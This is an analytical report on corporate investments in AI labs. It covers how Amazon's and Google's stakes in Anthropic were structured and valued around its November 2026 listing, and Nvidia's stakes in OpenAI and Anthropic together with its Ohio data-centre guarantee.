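Two months before the April deal, Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, as The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* noted. Only $15 billion was due at first. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) reproduces the terms for the other $35 billion from Amazon's quarterly report. Amazon may buy those shares at any time. Subject to the contract's other conditions, it must buy them once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the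 United States, whichever happens first.

OpenAI in turn expanded its existing $38 billion AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon says OpenAI also agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027. Anthropic's agreement covers up to five gigawatts. Amazon owns part of both labs, which compete directly, and both have promised to run models on its chips.

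### How a 12% cap allowed a stake of more than 14%

In mid-November, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%. Amazon's stake can exceed the 12% ownership cap in its contract with Anthropic because the cap limits only how many of Amazon's convertible notes can turn into shares at any one time. It does not force Amazon to give up shares it gets in other ways.

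Amazon's notes could convert into a total of 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. Amazon could have waived the cap and converted them all, but chose not to, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic issued only 293 million of these shares at the listing. The other 1.55 billion remain in "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by maturity. Amazon's preferred shares also converted into about 1.64 billion common shares, which brought its total to 1.94 billion, or 14.6% of the company, according to the final prospectus.

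The 1.64 billion shares from Amazon's preferred stock were already 12.4% of all shares outstanding, so no notes could have converted if the 12% cap were measured against that total. Most likely, the contract uses a larger total that includes shares Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. That total is plausible because it falls between Cape Fear Advisors' counts of 13.2 billion shares outstanding and 18.1 billion including everything that Anthropic's plans and contracts allow it to issue.

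Google has its own cap of 14.99%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explained that if Google's purchase at the listing had taken it over the cap, it would have received fewer shares and a note for the rest. Google stayed below the cap, ending up with 13.4%. The filing had projected 13.7% based on a price of $74 a share, at which $10 billion would have bought 135 million shares. At the final price of $83, it bought 120 million.

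These percentages slipped again almost immediately. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, had bought all 147 million extra shares available to them. With those shares included, Amazon's stake works out at 14.5% and Google's at 13.3%.

### What the stakes are worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the $83 offer price, Amazon held about $161 billion of its shares and Google about $147 billion. Lichtenberg put their combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion, after subtracting the roughly $51 billion they had invested. He left out most of the shares tied to Amazon's notes. The omitted shares were worth another $128 billion, and including them brings the gain to about $385 billion.

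Much of this comes from Amazon's early notes, which convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The listing price was about 40 times the lower figure and 16 times the higher one. Google paid the same price as the public for the shares it bought with its last $10 billion.

The Anthropic stake had already raised Amazon's reported profits. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter reports two gains, mainly from Anthropic, that total $16.8 billion, or 42% of the company's pre-tax income. Some of the gains arose when notes converted into preferred shares, and the rest when Anthropic sold shares to other investors at a higher price. None of the gains were cash from selling shares.

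Before the listing, the value of the notes also depended partly on judgement. Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic, which records them as debt, valued them at $130.5 billion. At $83 a share, they were worth $152.8 billion.

### What Amazon and Google can do without votes

Amazon and Google both hold Class N shares in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), these carry the same rights as the Class A shares that the public bought, except that they have no vote unless the law requires one. They generally become Class A shares, with votes, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon and Google can therefore collect any dividends and sell at the market price. The shares Google bought at the listing have no lock-up (a contractual ban on selling for the first months), but securities law restricts their resale.

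Even voting shares would not have given Amazon and Google control of Anthropic. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single special share, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google are in a much weaker position than Microsoft is at OpenAI, where Microsoft's approval rights let it block a restructuring.

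Amazon and Google have more influence as suppliers and sellers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of other labs they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Amazon and Google also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, bill them and keep a fee. Sales through cloud providers, including Microsoft, made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The share for the first nine months of 2026 was 44%, so direct sales must have grown faster over the summer. A cloud provider that stopped promoting Claude could still do Anthropic a lot of damage, and Anthropic acknowledged that the arrangement lets the providers see its prices and commercial terms.

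The lack of votes also makes the relationship harder to follow. Companies must describe their dealings with major shareholders, but the rules define a major shareholder by voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that Anthropic's largest relationships therefore fall outside the sections of the prospectus meant to show them.

### The stated reasons and the terms

Jassy gave chips as the main reason for the April deal. He said Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Trainium reflected the two companies' progress on custom chips, which he described as much cheaper for customers. His explanation is supported by the capacity condition on Amazon's further investment and by Anthropic's commitment to three generations of Trainium, with the right to buy later ones. Anthropic's engineers also talk to Amazon's chip designers almost daily.

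They fit less well with at least one cloud company's public claim, made before the FTC's study, that its investment was separate from the lab's cloud commitment. Amazon's announcement introduced the $5 billion with the word "Separately". That may be true of the first payment. But if the later payments depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes, someone at Amazon was negotiating the investment and the cloud commitment together.

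In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon presented the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence of Trainium's momentum. In 2016, Microsoft's staff had hoped for a similar "halo effect" from OpenAI. Amazon's evidence is somewhat weakened by the fact that it was financing both customers, but it still has some value because Anthropic has promised Amazon far more than Amazon has paid it. Jassy also told investors in October that Amazon planned to start selling Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027 because of demand from other customers.

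Jassy's second reason is customer choice. He expects there to be six to eight frontier models of similar quality within two or three years, and most companies to use several of them, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on the October call with investors. He wants companies to use them through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. This explains why Amazon would work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but not why it needed to own part of either, because Bedrock can sell a lab's models without Amazon owning shares in the lab.

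Financial return was a less prominent reason in these announcements, but it has been by far the largest benefit. Amazon's Anthropic shares and notes were together worth about $289 billion at the listing price. The AWS commitment is worth at least $110 billion over ten years in revenue, not profit. These figures don't show that Jassy expected such a return in 2023. Amazon chose notes that Anthropic would have to repay if they did not convert, which suggests that it also considered what would happen if the investment went badly.

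Google's motive is harder to judge because its executives have said less. When Anthropic expanded its use of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in October 2025, Kurian attributed the decision to their efficiency and performance for the price. Anthropic's commitment to Google is large enough to make chip sales a credible motive for investing. But an investor that cared about the value of its shares would ask for revenue targets, and these would protect Google's money even if Anthropic bought no more TPUs than it had promised.

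### Why Google funds a rival to Gemini

One objection to Google's investment is that Anthropic's Claude competes with Google's Gemini models for many of the same business customers. Google's money and chips help Anthropic train better versions of Claude, which could take sales from Gemini. Amazon has the same problem with its Nova models, but Google has more to lose because Gemini is a much stronger competitor than Nova.

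Google has answered that its cloud is open to other AI companies. When Google and Anthropic announced their partnership in February 2023, Kurian said that Google Cloud was providing open infrastructure for the next generation of AI start-ups. That is a good reason to rent chips to Anthropic, but it does not fully justify owning more than 13% of the company.

The better defence is that refusing to invest would probably not have held Anthropic back for long. By April 2026 other investors were offering it money at more than twice the valuation Amazon paid. If Claude does take customers from Gemini, Google at least earns cloud revenue, a fee on sales through its marketplace and a share of Anthropic's growth in value.

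This defence is weaker for chips than for money. Anthropic could easily raise capital elsewhere, but it could not easily find several gigawatts of computing capacity, and Google cannot use the TPUs it rents to Anthropic for Gemini. Google may have decided that the contract was worth giving up those chips, or it may expect to have enough for both. Its executives have not explained publicly how they would divide the supply in a shortage.

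Anthropic also sees a risk to itself. It wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are difficult to anticipate or mitigate fully. Lina Khan, who had opened the FTC's study, said in the week of the listing that the stakes create the kind of deep conflicts that had worried regulators.

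## Nvidia: its two investment teams and their reasons

Nvidia sells AI labs most of the chips they train on, directly or through cloud providers. It received no order from the FTC and was not a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, and no internal emails like Kevin Scott's have become public. Its reasons for investing are therefore known only from its own statements and filings and from press reports.

Nvidia's quarterly report shows that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to 26 July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. It had committed to invest another $25 billion, some of it in AI labs.

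### The executives

Two teams buy stakes for Nvidia. In an undated blog post, probably from 2023, Nvidia said that Vishal Bhagwati, its head of corporate development, oversaw corporate investments and that Sid Siddeek headed its venture arm, NVentures. It's unclear whether they still hold these posts, and Nvidia's current NVentures web page does not name the arm's head. Another programme, Inception, offers start-ups technical help, marketing and introductions to investors.

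By 2023, Nvidia's corporate team had backed the large language model developers Cohere and Inflection, as well as the cloud provider CoreWeave, although press accounts often credit NVentures with Nvidia's stakes in AI labs. Most of the NVentures examples in Nvidia's post were in fields such as drug discovery and manufacturing, but NVentures had also backed Twelve Labs and Luma AI, which train models for video and images.

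The corporate team has also made more investments than NVentures. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s A.I. Bets Beyond GPUs* (2026) cites a count of 177 funding rounds for Nvidia itself over two decades and 83 for NVentures. The data company PitchBook counted about 67 for Nvidia and 30 for NVentures in 2025 alone. The stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic most likely belong to the corporate team too, but the public record does not show who negotiated them.

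Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years, usually explained the deals in public. He resigned as chief executive, president and director on 12 November 2026, after press reports about extramarital affairs, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive. Five days later, she told analysts that it was "business as usual at Nvidia", according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). The next permanent chief executive, whether Kress or someone else, may take a different view of the investments.

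### From a small stake in OpenAI to $30 billion

Nvidia first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, reportedly putting $100 million into a $6.6 billion round. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion over time, while OpenAI planned to install up to 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. The industry measures large data centres by the electrical power they use, and Nvidia puts the total cost of one gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion. Ten gigawatts would therefore cost $500 billion to $600 billion, and the full $100 billion from Nvidia would have covered between a sixth and a fifth of that.

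Nvidia's proposed investment in OpenAI would have been the largest ever made in a start-up, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Is Accelerating Its Investing Spree in AI Startups* (2025). But the two companies had signed only a letter of intent and never finalised the deal. In February 2026 Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion round, which Amazon also joined.

There are conflicting explanations for the change. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside Nvidia had doubts about the larger plan, and that Huang had privately criticised a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business. Huang publicly denied being unhappy with OpenAI. In March he said that the full $100 billion was probably no longer possible because OpenAI was preparing to go public. That might explain why Nvidia would not make further private investments, but not why the companies had failed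 to sign a contract in the five months before the February round.

### The agreement with Microsoft and Anthropic

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud and planned to use up to one gigawatt of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia made part of its investment in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round.

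Some of the money Anthropic pays Microsoft will therefore go to Nvidia, which supplies the machines. Nvidia's estimates for a site in Ohio imply that it earns roughly $35 billion to $47 billion in revenue per gigawatt of its systems. On those figures, a $10 billion investment accompanied a possible order worth at least three times as much.

Anthropic was also the large lab that relied most on other companies' chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, so Nvidia had more to gain from a closer relationship with it than with a lab that already used Nvidia's chips for almost everything. Huang said publicly at the time only that the deal was "a dream come true" and that Nvidia had long admired Anthropic's work.

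### What the executives said, and what others inferred

People often attribute Nvidia's reasons for investing to Bhagwati and Siddeek personally. Nvidia's blog post describes both men as champions of its strategy but does not quote Bhagwati. It quotes Siddeek only about an early job helping Huang present Nvidia to investors, when they worked in a trailer that "shook when the door opened".

According to the post, Nvidia's corporate investments are meant to lead to joint technical work, improve its platform and bring more companies onto it. NVentures also aims for "strong financial returns".

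Huang gave broader reasons when he defended the stakes in labs on a call with investors in November 2025. He said it was important that Nvidia's chips run all the top models, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he said. According to a summary by Longport, an investment app, he also wanted closer technical cooperation, wider use of CUDA (the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips) and shares in "once-in-a-generation" companies.

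The last of these reasons is financial. Nvidia's earlier post had mentioned a financial aim only for NVentures, so Huang was extending it to the big corporate stakes. He had been blunter the month before, when he told CNBC that his only regret about xAI, Elon Musk's lab, was not giving Musk more money.

According to PitchBook research cited in Axios's *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals*, Nvidia backs several labs because it doesn't care which one wins. Its investments fit that explanation. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Nvidia has invested in France's Mistral, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, and it supplied $800 million of a $2 billion round for Reflection AI. Huang's wish to run every leading model also fits, but it is about selling chips to all the labs, which Nvidia could do without owning part of them.

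In autumn 2025, The Information gave a less flattering explanation: Nvidia was investing to buy influence and deter threats as well as to sell chips. The threat is real, since Google and Amazon rent out their own AI chips and OpenAI has released one for inference. But if Nvidia invested to keep OpenAI from developing a chip, it failed. It is more plausible that Nvidia had a more modest aim, to keep its systems in use for training while labs try alternatives for other work.

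Kress's documented role is mainly financial. She signed the securities filing for Nvidia's largest commitment to an OpenAI project, while Huang publicly argued for it.

### Does Nvidia finance its own sales?

Critics say that Nvidia gives its customers the money to buy its chips, which makes demand look stronger than it is. This resembles the circular spending that FTC staff described, with chips in place of cloud services. Nvidia's high margins make the arrangement especially attractive to the company. In the quarter to July 2026, its products cost about 25 cents per dollar of sales to supply. If a lab spent a $10 billion investment entirely on Nvidia's products, supplying them would cost Nvidia about $2.5 billion. As with Amazon's cloud, this advantage disappears if Nvidia would have sold the chips anyway.

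Huang replied that Nvidia supplies only a small fraction of the capital that leading labs need. This is true over several years. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that OpenAI's existing and possible commitments represent roughly $600 billion of Nvidia systems through 2030, 20 times Nvidia's $30 billion investment. His argument is less convincing for individual funding rounds. Nvidia provided 27% of OpenAI's $110 billion round, and it and Amazon, another supplier, together promised almost three-quarters of the total.

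The totals also suggest that most of Nvidia's growth is not its own money coming back. Its revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year was about $178 billion, $87 billion more than a year earlier. Even if every company Nvidia invested in then had immediately spent all the money on Nvidia's products, that would account for less than half of the increase. The comparison is rough, because a company with new equity can usually borrow more, so one dollar from Nvidia may support more than one dollar of orders.

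Nvidia also supports some customers without buying their shares. In September 2025 it agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, at a potential cost of about $6.3 billion. By July 2026 it had committed $36 billion to renting capacity from specialised AI cloud companies. Those commitments shrink as the companies find other customers. They matter more to the objection than their accounting suggests, because they let a customer order chips before it has found enough demand for them.

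### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's biggest promise of this kind is for a data centre campus in Ohio that SoftBank-backed SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on the news. By 14 August the figure under discussion was below $120 billion, according to Hong's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026).

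The talks ended on 17 August, when the companies signed a deal that caps Nvidia's payments at $105 billion. The deal covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Nvidia may choose to support about 3.8 more. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

SB Energy will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must try to find another tenant at the same price and then try to sell, as Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed $10 billion for one part of the campus and a sale brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

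Dina's title slightly overstates the distinction. According to Nvidia's quarterly report, the guarantees cover "defined portions of lease and power payments", so they support some of what OpenAI owes as well as the value of the buildings.

A guarantee exposes Nvidia to OpenAI differently from owning its shares:

| | Shares bought in 2026 | Ohio guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Nvidia if OpenAI pays its bills | $30 billion | Nothing |
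| Most Nvidia can lose | $30 billion | $105 billion |
| Benefit if OpenAI grows | The shares rise in value | More chip sales, but no share of OpenAI's profits |
| What Nvidia gets in return | Part ownership | Almost exclusive supply of AI systems to the site |

The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantee. Each part of the guarantee takes effect only when the corresponding part of the campus opens, starting in 2028, and the amount falls as OpenAI pays its lease. Nvidia's obligations also end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse anything Nvidia pays, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*, but it might be unable to do so if it had defaulted because it ran out of money.

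Nvidia's stated reason is that labs are growing faster than their credit. They may have plenty of customers but lack the financial record to sign 20-year contracts for land, power and buildings on their own. The State of AI reported that Huang published the company's case on LinkedIn. He answered the charge of circular financing with "No. OpenAI will pay the lease."

He was right that Nvidia isn't giving OpenAI the rent, but OpenAI needed Nvidia's promise to pay because its own wasn't enough for those financing the campus. Nvidia is taking on credit risk to make possible sales that it expects to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of systems on the site. This is normal for a manufacturer and can be profitable, but it means some of the demand for Nvidia's chips depends on its own willingness to bear losses.

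Nvidia argues that it could find another tenant because so many companies use its systems, and during a shortage of computing it probably could. But OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump, when other labs would also need less computing. Nvidia could then have to make payments under the guarantee while its OpenAI shares lost value and its chip sales weakened.

In August Nvidia also announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI data centres over time, though it said the plans depended on final agreements. If those firms lend without asking Nvidia to cover their losses, their lending will be better evidence of demand than Nvidia's own investments.
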